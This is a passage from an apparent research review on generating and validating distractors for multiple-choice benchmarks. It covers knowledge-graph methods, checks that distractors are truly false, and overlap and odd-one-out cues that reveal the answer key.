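For DeepSeek-V3, the graph accounts for little of this drop. Options written without it had already lowered the average by 8.0 points, and the graph lowered it by another 2.1. More than half of those 2.1 points come from MedXpert. On the other five sets, DeepSeek-V3 averaged 63.3% without the graph and 62.3% with it, and on MedBullets and MedQA the graph made the questions easier. The graph accounted for more of the total drop in the three Qwen models, about 40% to 50%.

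On MedXpert, the hardest set, the new options made the questions easier for every model. Yang and colleagues suggest that DeepSeek-V3 may not understand such complex material well enough to write hard distractors. The new questions may also have had fewer options. MedXpert's text questions have ten options, and although Yang and colleagues describe generating as many distractors as each question needs, their published prompt specifies exactly three. If three distractors replaced nine, the accuracy expected from random guessing rose from 10% to 25%.

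The results for Qwen2.5-7B, the weakest model, partly fit this explanation. It scored 11.4% on the original MedXpert options and 24.2% on the options written without the graph, each close to its chance rate. With KGGDG options it scored 14.4%. If those questions did have four options, the distractors must have drawn the model away from the key, since blind guessing would have scored about 25%.

Yang and colleagues do not report having experts check the new options, so some of the drop on the other sets may come from distractors that are also correct.

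### One false chain for each hop

KGGDG's paths contain no false link, so its distractors aren't connected to specific errors. *CRiT-QA* (Yun, Kwon and Kim, 2026) designs each false path to leave the correct path at a known hop. It starts from MuSiQue, whose questions require facts from several paragraphs and come already divided into sub-questions. A language model turns the sub-questions and their answers into a chain of N triples. It then replaces the object of each triple with an invented one and rewrites the paragraphs to match, so that the model being tested can't answer from memory.

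The language model next writes N false chains, one for each hop. Chain j agrees with the correct chain until hop j. There it switches to a different relation and a new object of the same type, such as one town for another, and continues from that object. One question in the paper asks which county contains the birthplace of Mark Dismore, a racing driver. With made-up names, its chains could look like this:

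- **Correct chain:** Dismore was born in Larkmere, and Larkmere lies in Osric County.
- **False from hop 1:** Dismore went to school in Pellworth, and Pellworth borders Varley County.
- **False from hop 2:** Dismore was born in Larkmere, and Larkmere borders Quillan County.

The language model also writes a short supporting paragraph for each false hop. Chain j has N − j + 1 hops of its own, so a question needs at most

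N + (N − 1) + … + 1 = N(N + 1)/2

false paragraphs. That is three for a two-hop question and ten for a four-hop question. The model under test receives these together with the paragraphs for the correct chain and must write an answer, since CRiT-QA has no options to choose from.

Yun and colleagues measured the effect of each change by exact match, the percentage of answers that match the expected wording:

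| Paragraphs supplied | Gemini-2.5-Pro | Qwen2.5-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Original facts | 59.08 | 34.96 |
| Invented facts | 50.86 | 24.77 |
| Invented facts and false chains | 47.74 | 19.30 |
| None | 0.00 | 0.00 |

The zeros confirm that memory didn't help. Both models lost more from the invented facts than from the false chains. Gemini-2.5-Pro's 3.1-point loss from the false chains is uncertain, because Yun and colleagues' main results give it 44.27 on the full test rather than 47.74. Yun and colleagues don't explain this 3.47-point gap, which is larger than the loss.

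Scores were lowest on four-hop questions for every model. GPT-4o's score, for example, fell from 43.84 on two-hop questions to 36.71 on three-hop and 31.85 on four-hop. Questions with more hops have both a longer correct chain and more false paragraphs, so these figures don't show which caused the decline.

With this design, a wrong answer can suggest which hop failed. In the example, "Varley County" suggests an error at the first hop, and "Quillan County" suggests an error at the second. But Yun and colleagues report only exact match and F1, a measure of word overlap, and don't report how often wrong answers matched the end of each false chain. The test would be easy to turn into multiple choice, because the ends of the N false chains would provide N distractors, each corresponding to one hop.

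### Writing a rationale with each set of distractors

Alhazmi, Sheng and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond Fine-Tuning*, used explanations instead of a graph. For each new question, their program retrieves the five most similar questions from a collection with human-written distractors. GPT-3.5 sees these examples e₁ to e₅, followed by the new question and its answer x, and writes distractors ŷ:

ŷ = LLM(e₁ ⊕ … ⊕ e₅ ⊕ x)

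In another version, each example also includes a rationale, which is a model-written, step-by-step explanation of the question, its answer and its distractors. GPT-3.5 must then write both distractors and a rationale for the new question.

The rationales can change the kind of mistake the distractors represent. One question asks for the common name of H₂O. Without rationales, GPT-3.5 generated hydrogen peroxide, carbon dioxide and ammonia, which are other simple compounds. With rationales, it generated oxygen, hydrogen and carbon. Someone who confuses a compound with its elements might choose oxygen or hydrogen, both of which the human author had also used as distractors.

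The rationales did not clearly improve the distractors. Alhazmi and colleagues used F1@3 to measure how well the three generated distractors matched the human-written ones. Adding rationales raised this score from 16.53 to 17.03 on SciQ but lowered it slightly on the other four science and general-knowledge sets. Human raters judged the distractors less difficult with rationales (3.15 out of 5) than without (3.51), but they assessed only 30 questions, so this difference may be due to chance.

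Alhazmi and colleagues' formulas list the distractors before the rationale. If GPT-3.5 wrote them in that order, its rationale for the new question could not have influenced the distractors.

Other methods specify the error in advance. Besides reversed causality and wrong step order, the prompt in *Programming with Data* lists a missing precondition, a principle applied too broadly and a correct outcome with the wrong mechanism. *Building Self-Evolving Agents via Experience-Driven Lifelong Learning* (2025) assigns a different named fallacy to each distractor and requires an explanation of how a student would arrive at it, for example by doing the first step correctly and forgetting the second. *Tailoring Diagnostic Modeling to Individual Learners* (2025) starts from a real student's past answers. A tree search reconstructs reasoning that could have produced the wrong ones, a model summarises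 that reasoning as a misconception, and the method applies the misconception to a new question.

An explanation written for a distractor may not lead to it. Ikram, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Many Paths to the Same Mistake*, asked Claude Sonnet 4 to write a student's reasoning for a given wrong answer to a mathematics problem. In one problem, Julia buys a package of plastic spoons, her husband gives her 5 more, she uses 3 and has 12 left. The correct answer is 10, but the student answered 4. Claude solved the problem correctly, then subtracted 6 for no good reason to get 4.

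To test for this, Ikram and colleagues removed the final answer from each piece of reasoning and had a small model, trained to continue a student's errors without correcting them, work out the result. It reached the intended wrong answer for only 42.9% of 26,584 pieces of reasoning. The small model caused some of these failures, since it recovered the wrong answer in only 70.2% of cases on the test data, where the reasoning and answer matched. Even so, the result suggests that many pieces of the generated reasoning don't lead to their intended answers.

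### What a wrong choice can show about the failed hop

If each distractor results from one known error, choosing it is evidence of that error. *From Mastery Profile to Simulated Response* (2026) maps each wrong option to the step in the correct reasoning chain where an error would produce it. In one algebra item, option B, (25/4)m = 5, inverts the rate. Option C, (4/25)m = 95, has the correct rate but the wrong number on the right-hand side. Option A contains both errors, so it can't be mapped to a single step.

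A multiple-choice item usually has too few options to cover every combination of errors. In a three-hop question, at least one hop can fail in 2³ − 1 = 7 ways, but a four-option item has only three distractors. A model whose errors lead to an answer that isn't listed has to choose another option, and that choice reflects how it guesses.

Different errors can also lead to the same option. Someone could get 4 in the spoon problem by calculating 12 − 5 − 3, or by ignoring the gift and dividing 12 by 3. Ikram and colleagues filtered out reasoning that was unrealistic or didn't lead to the wrong answer. Of the 1,848 questions that still had at least one error path, 52.6% had two or more distinct paths to the same wrong answer. Language models judged which paths were realistic and distinct, and the results show which errors are possible rather than which ones students make. Still, one possible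 alternative is enough to make a test builder's diagnosis uncertain.

Guessing can look like reasoning errors. Suppose each test item has three distractors, each matching an error at a different hop. A model that knows 60% of the answers and guesses blindly on the rest will choose each distractor on 10% of items. A model that never guesses but fails at each hop on 10% of items will give the same results.

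An uneven pattern is more informative, because blind guessing spreads errors evenly. *Before Words, Beyond Speech* (2026) uses this comparison for a test of nonverbal social reasoning in which each question has one distractor written by an expert and two written by a model. The expert's distractor received 22.1% of the 7,645 wrong answers, compared with the 33.3% expected from an even spread. The tested models therefore chose the machine-written distractors more often than blind guessing would predict, but the figures don't show whether the ideas or the wording caused this. The same doubt would apply if a second-hop distractor received more than its share of wrong answers.

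Some failures involve no wrong hop. *Hop, Skip, and Overthink* (2025) classifies models' written reasoning by comparing it with the correct chain. In one category, every hop is right but the model draws the wrong conclusion. In another, the answer is correct but the model skips some of the required hops. A test builder who sees only the chosen letter can't identify either case.

Changing the prompt and asking again gives stronger evidence. A model that prescribes amoxicillin-clavulanate to the patient with the penicillin allergy may have overlooked the allergy or may not know that the drug contains a penicillin. Chen and colleagues repeated the allergy list at the end of the prompt, which corrected 85.4% of the cases where a model had prescribed a drug despite a recorded allergy. Most of these errors were therefore probably oversights, because the repeated list gives no information about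 what a drug contains. But the reminder also hints that allergies matter, so it may have prompted the models to check something they would not otherwise have considered.

Jo and Choi also gave their two models the entire correct path along with the question. Accuracy rose to 96.5% and 97.9%, from below 70% without the graph. This doesn't show which hop failed, because the path includes the answer. For the betaxolol question, a tester could instead reveal only that the drug interacts with adrenoceptor β1. If the model still fails, the tester could add that the gene ADRB1 encodes this protein. The hint that leads to a correct answer would indicate which fact the model had been missing.

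## Checking that a wrong answer is wrong

Penalizing a model for choosing a distractor is fair only if the distractor is wrong. Perturbation makes this hard to guarantee because a statement close to a true one is often true too, as when a looser relation or a broader class replaces the original. Many relations also have several correct objects, so changing "German" to "Italian" in "German is an official language of Switzerland" gives another true statement. A stem may also have two correct options if it omits a detail such as the month, since a sea-ice measurement can be right for March and wrong for September.

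For *CoDEx*, Safavi and Koutra (2020) built a test of whether programs can tell true triples from false ones. The usual way to make a false triple is to replace one part of a true one at random, but existing programs rejected such triples very easily. To get harder ones, Safavi and Koutra had five models predict the objects of triples from Wikidata. They kept each prediction that ranked in a model's top ten, had the same type as the true object and formed a triple missing from their graph. They then labelled these candidates by hand, because some could be true facts that the graph lacked. Two outside annotators relabelled a sample of 100, and their labels matched Safavi and Koutra's 89.5% of the time on average. In most of the disagreements, Safavi and Koutra had labelled a triple true and the annotator had not.

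Filtering for plausibility also made the candidates more likely to be true, since the models had learned from true triples. Builders of distractors face the same trade-off, and the harder a candidate is to reject, the more carefully they have to check that it is false.

### Four logical tests for each candidate

In an ontology, a program can do some of this checking. The pipeline of Vaidya and colleagues edits the correct description C of a class A to get a candidate C′, then runs the HermiT reasoner to determine how the two are related. Below, O ⊨ X means that X follows from the ontology O, and ⊥ stands for a class that can have no members.

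1. O ⊨ A ⊑ C′: everything in A must fit the candidate.
2. O ⊨ A ⊓ C′ ⊑ ⊥: nothing in A can fit the candidate.
3. O ⊨ C ⊑ C′: everything that fits the correct description also fits the candidate.
4. O ⊨ C′ ⊑ C: everything that fits the candidate also fits the correct description.

The results sort each candidate into one of six categories:

| Category | Test 1 | Test 2 | Test 3 | Test 4 | Use |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
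| Contradiction | No | Yes | – | – | Distractor |
| Non-entailed but satisfiable | No | No | – | – | Distractor |
| Weakening | Yes | – | Yes | No | Distractor |
| Incomparable | Yes | – | No | No | Distractor |
| Strengthening | Yes | – | No | Yes | Discarded |
| Equivalent | Yes | – | Yes | Yes | Discarded |

Tests 3 and 4 matter only for candidates that pass test 1, so the program skips them for the rest.

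The discarded categories show that comparing the wording of two options is not enough, because an edit that looks like an ordinary distractor can produce a correct answer. Suppose the key is that a Margherita pizza has at least one cheese topping. Replacing "cheese" with "mozzarella" gives a strengthening, which is true and more specific than the key, so it would be the better answer. Now suppose the key is that a pizza has at least one base, in an ontology that never allows a second base. Changing "at least one" to "exactly one" gives an equivalent description, because the two phrases fit the same pizzas.

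Vaidya and colleagues took the terms contradiction, weakening and strengthening from research on repairing inconsistent ontologies. In that field a weakening is useful because a looser statement can replace one that causes a conflict, but in a multiple-choice item it is supposed to be a wrong answer.

### Distractors that are true

Weakenings and incomparable descriptions pass test 1, so they are true of every member of the class. Vaidya and colleagues claim that a reasoner formally verified the distractors as incorrect, but HermiT proved only the contradictions false. Only about 90 of the 7,473 distractors in the materials benchmark (three for each of its 2,491 items) are contradictions. Weakenings and incomparable descriptions together make up 36.3% of the pizza distractors, 37.5% of the materials distractors and 52.4% of the disease distractors.

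A weakening counts as wrong only when the stem asks which option is best, but Vaidya and colleagues didn't require this wording in the stems they gave to the models. Their instructions let GPT-4.1 end a stem with either "which of the following..." or "which of the following best...". A stem ending "which of the following applies to a grain boundary?" would follow the instructions but make the "at least one" option as correct as the key.

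Even when the question asks for the "best" description, a model that chooses a weakening of the key has chosen a true statement. It may have interpreted "best" as something like "most natural" or "safest", so the choice is poor evidence that the model believes something false about the class. When neither of two true descriptions implies the other, "best" doesn't determine which to choose. For example, "part of a polycrystal" and "has exactly two crystals as members" describe different aspects of a grain boundary, and the second is the key only because the pipeline started from it. These cases are rare.

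All four tests apply to formulas, but the models read English, so HermiT can't catch wording errors such as the reversed relation in the grain-boundary item. GPT-5.4's quality scores only partly make up for this. The scoring guide for faithfulness covers only the correct option, so GPT-4.1 could accidentally turn a distractor into another correct description without lowering that score. An item also needs an average of only 3 across three scores, so it could pass with the lowest faithfulness score, 1, if it scored 4 on both clarity and relevance. Such cases are probably rare, since faithfulness averaged 4.80 out of 5 on the two larger benchmarks. But when a materials expert scored 20 of the items, the expert's mean was 3.33 and the automatic judge's was 4.0, and their scores differed by 1.33 points on average.

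### The open-world problem

HermiT left 61.4% of the materials distractors unsettled because ontologies follow the open-world assumption, which treats a missing fact as unknown, whereas the closed-world assumption treats it as false. Suppose an ontology states only that a Margherita has a mozzarella topping and a tomato topping. This does not imply that a Margherita has no ham. Proving that would require a further statement, such as that a Margherita has only mozzarella and tomato toppings.

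Large knowledge graphs lack many ordinary facts. According to *A Review of Relational Machine Learning for Knowledge Graphs* (2015), the place of birth was missing for 71% of the people in Freebase, a public graph since replaced by Wikidata. *Rethinking Knowledge Graph Evaluation Under the Open-World Assumption* (2022) describes the problem formally, with G_full as the graph of all true facts about some set of entities and relations, and any real graph G as a part of it. A distractor is false only if its triple is absent from G_full, but a builder can check only that the triple is absent from G.

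A common compromise is the local closed-world assumption. If the graph lists at least one object for a subject and relation, the builder treats that list as complete. This works well for birthplaces, because a person has only one, but badly for the diseases that a drug treats, because the graph may list only two out of five.

The risk depends on how close the distractors are to the truth. Let q be the share of candidates that are true in the world and c the share of true facts that the graph contains. If the graph is no more likely to contain one true fact than another, the probability that a candidate is true although the graph lacks it is

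P(true | absent) = q(1 − c) / (q(1 − c) + 1 − q)

If a graph contains 70% of the true facts and 1% of candidate distractors are true, as might happen with random replacements, a candidate absent from the graph has a 0.3% chance of being true. Fewer than 1% of items with three such distractors would then include a true one. If 20% of candidates are true, as might happen with close neighbours, each absent candidate has a 7% chance of being true, and about 20% of items would include a true distractor. These inputs are invented, but they show that a graph complete enough to check random replacements can be far too incomplete to check close neighbours.

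### Are HiddenPathQA's distractors provably wrong?

Jo and Choi describe their distractors as "provably wrong" because the distractors do not satisfy the chain of relations that leads to the answer. Proving them wrong would take two assumptions, and either can be false. The first is that a chain missing from Wikidata does not hold in reality either. The second is that an option that does not satisfy the chain is also a wrong answer to the question.

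The missing glaucoma links in the betaxolol example would break the first step. A question that Jo and Choi discarded helps show how the second can break. The question was "What disease can thalidomide help with?", and the intended path ran through the protein cereblon and its gene to multiple myeloma. Jo and Choi dropped it because Wikidata also records directly that thalidomide treats multiple myeloma, so a model could skip the reasoning. But another disease may be reachable only by the route that the builder didn't use. Thalidomide also treats a painful skin complication of leprosy, which is a correct answer whether or not it is genetically associated with the cereblon gene.

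Jo and Choi's rule excludes entities on a path with the same meaning as the correct one. It should remove the leprosy complication if Wikidata records the treatment and the procedure classifies "treats" as equivalent to the longer chain. If Wikidata lacks the link, the rule cannot remove the complication.

Another of their questions asks through which economic sector habitat fragmentation "most plausibly" relates to the economy. The key is agriculture, because Wikidata lists it as both a cause of habitat fragmentation and an economic sector. KARPA, one of the graph-search systems they tested, followed links to urbanisation and answered "construction and services sectors". This was not an option, so a later step matched it to "restoration", which counted as an error. But roads and housing break up habitats, and construction is an economic sector. If construction had been an option and Wikidata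 did not list it as a cause, it would not have fit the chain of relations but would still have been a reasonable answer. The choice between agriculture and construction would then depend on "most plausibly", much as it depends on "best" for weakenings.

In practice, the evidence that the distractors are wrong comes from the manual review, but Jo and Choi are AI researchers checking questions on subjects that include anatomy, disease and law, so they may miss a lesser-known use of a drug. The models' high scores with the correct path in the prompt don't show that the distractors are wrong, because a model that has been given the answer need not consider whether another option is also true.

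Items whose key is "None" are the most vulnerable to distractors that turn out to be true. A true distractor gives an ordinary item a second correct answer, but it makes the key of a "None" item wrong, and any of the four distractors could do this. If each distractor had the invented 7% risk from above, about a quarter of "None" items would have a wrong key before any manual review.

### An audit of question sets built on graphs

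Graph-based answers are often wrong, even in the answer keys of existing question sets. Zhang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *Diagnosing and Addressing Pitfalls in KG-RAG Datasets*, inspected more than 1,000 question-answer pairs from 16 sets. Two annotators judged each pair independently and settled disagreements by discussion. The paper reports that 57% of the pairs were factually correct on average, though its results for the separate sets average about 56%. The rate was 52% for WebQSP and 49.3% for CWQ, the two most widely used sets. Rates ranged from 20% for MetaQA to 98.7% for FreebaseQA, whose questions are mostly simple look-ups. For most sets the annotators saw only 60 questions, so a rate near 50% could be off by about 13 points either way.

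The audit covers answer keys, not distractors, and it found several kinds of error. Some keys don't answer the question. For example, the key to "Where did Andy Murray start playing tennis?" was 2005. Others were out of date. Incomplete keys, which omit other correct answers, matter most for distractors. One question asks which heraldic supporters the British coat of arms includes, and its key gives "lion" but omits the unicorn. Another asks for a fossil from the Eocene and accepts only one species, although the period lasted over 20 million years.

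If someone turned these questions into multiple choice by adding neighbours of the key as distractors, the unicorn would be an obvious candidate. It has the same type as the lion and is close to it in the graph, but it is also a correct answer. The 57% figure doesn't measure how often this would happen, because it combines all kinds of error.

Zhang and colleagues also propose a remedy, a program that writes a formal query for each new question, runs it on Wikidata, and accepts the question only if the results match the proposed set of answers. In a manual check of 300 questions made this way, 96% were accurate. Someone building distractors could run the same kind of query and remove every result from the pool of wrong options. This would exclude the unicorn if Wikidata listed both supporters, but it can't exclude a correct answer that Wikidata doesn't list.

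### Requesting false options and verifying them

Many builders rely on an instruction to a language model to ensure that distractors are wrong. The prompt that Yang and colleagues used for their medical distractors requires every option to be "clearly incorrect" and forbids any that someone could interpret as even partially correct. It also requires options to be plausible enough to confuse experienced clinicians. These requirements are in tension, and nothing besides the model that writes the options checks whether they meet both. The model, DeepSeek-V3, must justify each distractor, but the prompt's example justifications, such as overlapping symptoms or a common misdiagnosis, explain why an option is tempting without giving evidence that it is false.

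Copying options from other questions avoids invented wording, but Bayram (2026) points out in *Turkish MMLU Pro* that an option wrong for its original question may be right for the new one.

*Arctic Questions, Missing Answers* (Wilcox, Gao and colleagues, 2026) sets a stricter standard for 194 questions drawn from research papers about the Arctic. A language model proposes four to six distractors for each question by changing a number, a category, a direction of change, the scope or an entity. A separate step keeps a candidate only if specific evidence in the source paper contradicts it under the conditions in the question, including place and time. This step rejects candidates that the paper doesn't mention, as well as any that a reasonable reading of the paper could support.

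Under this rule, the contradictions in Vaidya and colleagues' benchmarks would pass, but the weakenings and unsettled descriptions would not. The materials benchmark would lose almost 99% of its distractors. A builder who wants distractors that are close to the correct answer and provably false therefore needs a source detailed enough to rule them out. Research papers often are. For example, a paper that reports a 12% decline also contradicts a claim of an 18% decline at the same site over the same period.

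Wilcox and colleagues then made a second version of each question by replacing the correct answer with a fourth distractor. Both versions included an option to abstain, which was the correct response in the second. Across eight models, abstention rose by an average of only 5.05 percentage points from the first version to the second. The rise was statistically significant for two models, Claude Fable 5.1 and ChatGPT Astra, at about 11 points each. The models may have failed to notice that no option was correct. Some may also have picked a distractor that was defensible, since the distractors were checked automatically. Wilcox and colleagues warn that automated judging can preserve errors shared between models, and they present their accepted items as machine-approved rather than as a gold standard.

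## How single edits can point to the correct answer

A distractor can be provably false and still help a test-taker find the key. When each distractor is the key with one part changed, a test-taker can compare the options and work out which one the others came from without reading the stem. This shortcut is called the overlap cue, because the key is the option that shares the most elements with the others.

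### Counting the differences between options

We can treat each option as a list of elements, such as a number, a relation and a concept. The difference between two options is the number of elements that differ between them. An option's total is the sum of its differences from all the other options, so an option with a low total has a lot in common with the rest.

Suppose the key is (a, b, c) and the three distractors are (x, b, c), (a, y, c) and (a, b, z), so that each changes a different element. The key differs from each distractor in one element, for a total of 3 differences. Each distractor differs from the key in one element and from each of the other two distractors in two, for a total of 1 + 2 + 2 = 5. A test-taker who picks the option with the lowest total gets the key.

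The cue disappears if all three distractors change the same element to different values, as in (x, b, c), (y, b, c) and (z, b, c). Any two options then differ only in that element, so each option has a total of 3 differences from the other three.

The same reasoning covers any number of options. Let k be the number of distractors, each made by a single edit, and suppose that n of them, including the one in question, change the same element to different values. That distractor differs from the key in one element, from the n − 1 distractors that share its edited element in one, and from the other k − n distractors in two:

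1 + (n − 1) + 2(k − n) = 2k − n

Suppose each of k distractors changes one element of the key. For each option, count the elements in which it differs from each other option, and add up the counts. The key's total is k, because it differs from each distractor in one element. A distractor's total is 2k − n, where n is the number of distractors, including itself, that edit the same element. Since n is at most k, no distractor can have a lower total than the key, and a distractor can tie with it only if every edit falls on the same element. Adding options doesn't help hide the key. If nine distractors spread their edits evenly over three elements, the key's total is 9 and every distractor's is 15.

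If each of three distractors changes one of the correct answer's three elements, chosen at random, all three edits will fall on the same element in one item out of nine. A test-taker who can't see the stem, but always picks the option with the fewest total differences from the others and guesses among ties, would answer 8/9 + (1/9 × 1/4), or about 92%, of the items correctly. This assumes that the test-taker can tell where one element ends and the next begins.

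A builder can remove the cue by choosing two elements, giving each two values, and using all four combinations as the options: (a, b), (a, y), (x, b) and (x, y). In this crossed design, each option differs from two others in one element and from the third in both, so every option's differences total 4.

| How the builder makes three distractors | Key's total | Distractors' totals |
|---|---|---|
| Each changes a different element | 3 | 5, 5, 5 |
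| Two change one element, the third changes another | 3 | 4, 4, 5 |
| All three change the same element | 3 | 3, 3, 3 |
| Crossed design, two elements with two values each | 4 | 4, 4, 4 |

Crossing two elements makes one distractor wrong in two places, so it is easier to reject than a single edit. A test-taker who knows the right value of one element can also discard two options and has a 50% chance of guessing the key. If each distractor instead changes a different element, the same knowledge removes only one option and leaves a 33% chance, provided that the test-taker doesn't notice the overlap among the options. Crossing three elements would take eight options.

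The cue can remain even when a perturbation changes more than one element. The earlier edits of "a sword has a hilt as a part" would make an item whose distractors are "a hilt has a sword as a part", "a sword is made from a hilt" and "a sword has a trigger as a part". Reversing the relation changes both the subject and the object, so it counts as two differences. Adding up each option's differences from the other three gives 4 for the key and 7, 6 and 5 for the distractors. The key has the lowest total because it has the most common value for every element. Three options start with the sword, three use "has part", and two end with the hilt, the only object that appears twice.

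### The totals in the grain-boundary item

The two elements that vary in Vaidya and colleagues' grain-boundary item are the number of crystals the description requires and the type of crystal. In the table, "exactly three" stands for the distractor with a changed number.

| Option | How many | Type | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Key | Exactly two | Crystal | 3 |
| Changed number | Exactly three | Crystal | 4 |
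| Looser restriction | At least one | Crystal | 4 |
| Narrower class | Exactly two | Alloy crystal | 5 |

Two distractors change the first element and one changes the second, so the correct answer has the fewest total differences from the other options. A test-taker can pick it without reading the question or knowing what a grain boundary is.

The result depends slightly on how the test-taker divides the options. If they count the kind of restriction ("exactly" or "at least") and the number as separate elements, the totals are 4 for the key and 5, 7 and 6 for the distractors, in the order of the table. But if the changed number were one instead of three, "exactly one" and "at least one" would share a number. The "exactly one" option would then tie with the key at 4, and a guesser would be equally likely to pick either.

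Vaidya and colleagues did guard against a related cue. Each of their edits keeps the number of logical keywords, such as "exactly", "some" and "and", the same as in the key, so they argue that a test-taker cannot eliminate a distractor by comparing structure alone. Equal keyword counts do stop anyone from picking the most complex formula, but they don't affect which elements the options share. Ranking the candidates by similarity to the key doesn't prevent this overlap either.

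These totals are calculated from one published item and are not a measured rate. Vaidya and colleagues showed the stem to every model they tested and report no run with the options alone. The cue may also be less common in their other items, because the descriptions they started from average only 1.55 logical keywords in the materials ontology and 1.14 in the disease ontology. A typical disease description therefore has little to edit beyond one restriction and one class. When all three distractors replace the same class, the totals are equal.

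Distractors that a program makes from ordinary sentences can have the same pattern. *Generating Adequate Distractors for Multiple-Choice Questions* (2020) prints three items based on passages from SAT practice tests. One asks when ethics should apply, and the key is "when someone makes an economic decision". Two distractors replace "decision" with "request" and "proposition", and the third replaces "economic" with "political". The totals are again 3 for the key and 4, 4 and 5 for the distractors. The other two items divide their edits in the same way. All three show that builders publish such items, but they aren't independent evidence that the count works, since any item with its edits divided this way gives these totals.

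The cue works only when options have several elements. If every option is a single name, as in the betaxolol question, there is no overlap to count. The same would apply to the false chains in CRiT-QA if someone turned them into multiple-choice options giving only the last link of each chain, such as "Osric County" or "Varley County". If the options gave whole three-hop chains, the key and the chain that goes wrong at the last hop would tie for the fewest total differences from the other options, and a guesser could rule out the other two.

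### Convergence in human tests

The psychologists White and Zammarelli described this kind of cue in *Convergence principles* (1981). They proposed that in some common intelligence tests, the answer options together contain information about which one is correct, even without the question. They used set theory to state three principles for deducing the answer from the options, applied them to two intelligence tests, and reported an experiment that supported the idea.

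The NCCPA, which certifies physician assistants in the United States, warns item writers about convergence, a clue created by terms repeated across the options. Its *Guidelines Checklist Handout* (2022) gives the example of a correct answer that has the most terms in common with the distractors. Its *Test-Wise Clues to Avoid* (2020) adds that examinees can find such an answer from the repeated terms alone. The same document recommends rewriting the options so that no terms repeat, but accepts convergence that points to a wrong answer.

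The first recommendation is of little use for building distractors by perturbation, because near-copies repeat terms by design. The advice on a related clue is more helpful. When two options resemble each other and the rest don't, examinees tend to guess between those two, so NCCPA suggests writing two pairs of similar options. A crossed design does this for both of the elements it varies, because its four options form two pairs on each element.

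Physics teachers have tested how much such clues help students. They call the general skill testwiseness, meaning strategies that raise a score in any subject. DeVore, Stewart and Stewart (2016), in *Examining the effects of testwiseness in conceptual physics evaluations*, note that options can share features when a writer starts with the correct answer and then writes distractors to resemble it. Perturbation programs make distractors the same way.

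DeVore and colleagues altered the Force Concept Inventory, a test of Newtonian mechanics with 30 five-option questions, and 475 students each took one of three versions at the end of introductory physics courses. One version was meant to raise scores. Six of its questions gained a distractor paired with the correct answer, meaning that the two had parallel grammar and similar or opposite meanings, so that students who guessed between them would do better. But students averaged 47.2% on these questions, against 51.0% for students who took the original version. Another version was meant to lower scores, and five of its questions gained a distractor paired with a popular wrong answer. Students averaged 57.3% on those questions, against 56.8% on the originals.

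DeVore and colleagues conclude that the cues they added have little effect on students who have just learned the material, but their data are noisy. About 160 students took each version, and scores rose with all four kinds of change that should have lowered them, which suggests that the groups differed in ability or that chance played a large part. The study also tested a weaker cue than the one in single-edit items such as the grain-boundary item, where every distractor is a near-copy of the key. Their items had one extra distractor that resembled the key, while the others still expressed common misconceptions that attract students for reasons unrelated to wording.

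The evidence for the examiners' rules is uneven. DeVore and colleagues cite a review by Haladyna and Downing, who looked for studies behind 43 rules for writing multiple-choice tests and found none for nearly half.

The overlap rule fails when the distractors are not single edits of the key. In *Multiple-Choice Answers*, Smith (1998) printed five items from an Ohio high school graduation test without their stems and invited readers to find the answers. One item offers 2 5/8, 3 3/8, 3 7/8 and 2 7/8 inches. If the whole number and the fraction count as two elements, the options' total differences from the other three are 5, 5, 4 and 4. The rule favors the lowest total, which the last two options share, but the key is 2 5/8. The options don't cluster around the key because two of the distractors differ from it in both elements.

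### When the totals are equal

The correct answer can stand out even when all the distractors change the same element. Counting the differences between options treats any two different values as equally far apart, but a test-taker may know that some are closer than others.

Numbers are the simplest case. If the distractors for "exactly two" are "exactly one" and "exactly three", the options differ in only one element, but the correct answer is the middle value. Test builders can vary where the correct number ranks among the options, for example by offering two, three, four and five when the answer is two.

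Distractors made from neighbouring concepts can surround the key in the same way. If one distractor replaces "crystal" with a broader class and another replaces it with a narrower one, the key lies between them in the hierarchy. Siblings avoid this problem because any two children of the same parent are two links apart, so none is more central than the rest.

HiddenPathQA could have a weaker version of the problem. Each of its distractors lies within three hops of the answer, but two distractors could be up to six hops apart. A test-taker with a rough sense of which things are related might therefore find the answer by picking the most central option. Requiring all options to have the same type reduces this risk, because it tends to place the distractors near one another.

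Another cue can appear when every distractor is a weakening. Suppose a disease is "located in the heart" and the distractors replace "heart" with "organ", "body part" and "anatomical structure". All four options are true, and the key is the narrowest. A test-taker who can't see the stem but has learned that the questions ask for the best description can find the key by picking the most specific option. Such items may be common in the disease benchmark, because it has many weakenings and its ranking gives them priority.

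### The key as the odd one out

In other tests, the key is the option least like the rest, so its total difference from the other options is the highest instead of the lowest. This is called the odd-one-out cue. One of Smith's items asks which document was the first to outlaw slavery and offers the Northwest Ordinance, the Declaration of Independence, the US Constitution and the Bill of Rights. The key is the Northwest Ordinance, the only one of the four that isn't a famous founding document.

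The two cues contradict each other, so a test-taker has to know how the builder made the distractors to choose between them. The key is central when the distractors are edited copies of it, and it is the odd one out when the distractors resemble one another more than they resemble the key. In the grain-boundary item, the odd-one-out rule would select the alloy-crystal option, which has the highest total and is wrong. Distractors that a builder adds later to repair an item can also turn a central key into the odd one out.

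A model that picks the odd one out may have a better reason for its choice. In *BenchMarker*, a toolkit that checks multiple-choice tests for flaws, Balepur, Rajasekaran and colleagues (2026) discuss an item with the options soda can, Styrofoam plates, motor oil and medicine. Without the stem, a model could choose the soda can because it is the only drink. It could also notice that the other three don't degrade, infer that the question is about recycling, and choose the soda can. They consider only the first a serious shortcut, because the second amounts to answering the intended question.

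TruthfulQA, which tests whether models repeat common misconceptions, is the best-known benchmark with an odd-one-out cue. *New Improved Multiple Choice TruthfulQA*, by the benchmark's creators, explains that they first designed it for free-form answers. They wrote many of the reference answers as paraphrases of one another so that graders could recognise a false answer in different wordings. They then reused these answers as multiple-choice options, combining one correct answer with four or five wrong ones.

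If a question asks how long goldfish remember things, the options might be "a few seconds", "about three seconds", "almost no time at all" and "for months". Three options express the same myth, so a test-taker who knows nothing about fish can pick the fourth. This cue mattered little when testers scored each option separately, as in the original TruthfulQA evaluation. Models could use it once people began showing them all the options in a single prompt.

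In the post *Gaming TruthfulQA*, the AI researcher Alex Turner (TurnTrout, 2025) reported that a simple decision tree could in theory reach 79.6% on the multiple-choice version of TruthfulQA with the question hidden. A new version made in response has two options, one correct and one wrong. The wrong answers were chosen by hand and matched to the correct ones in format and length where possible.

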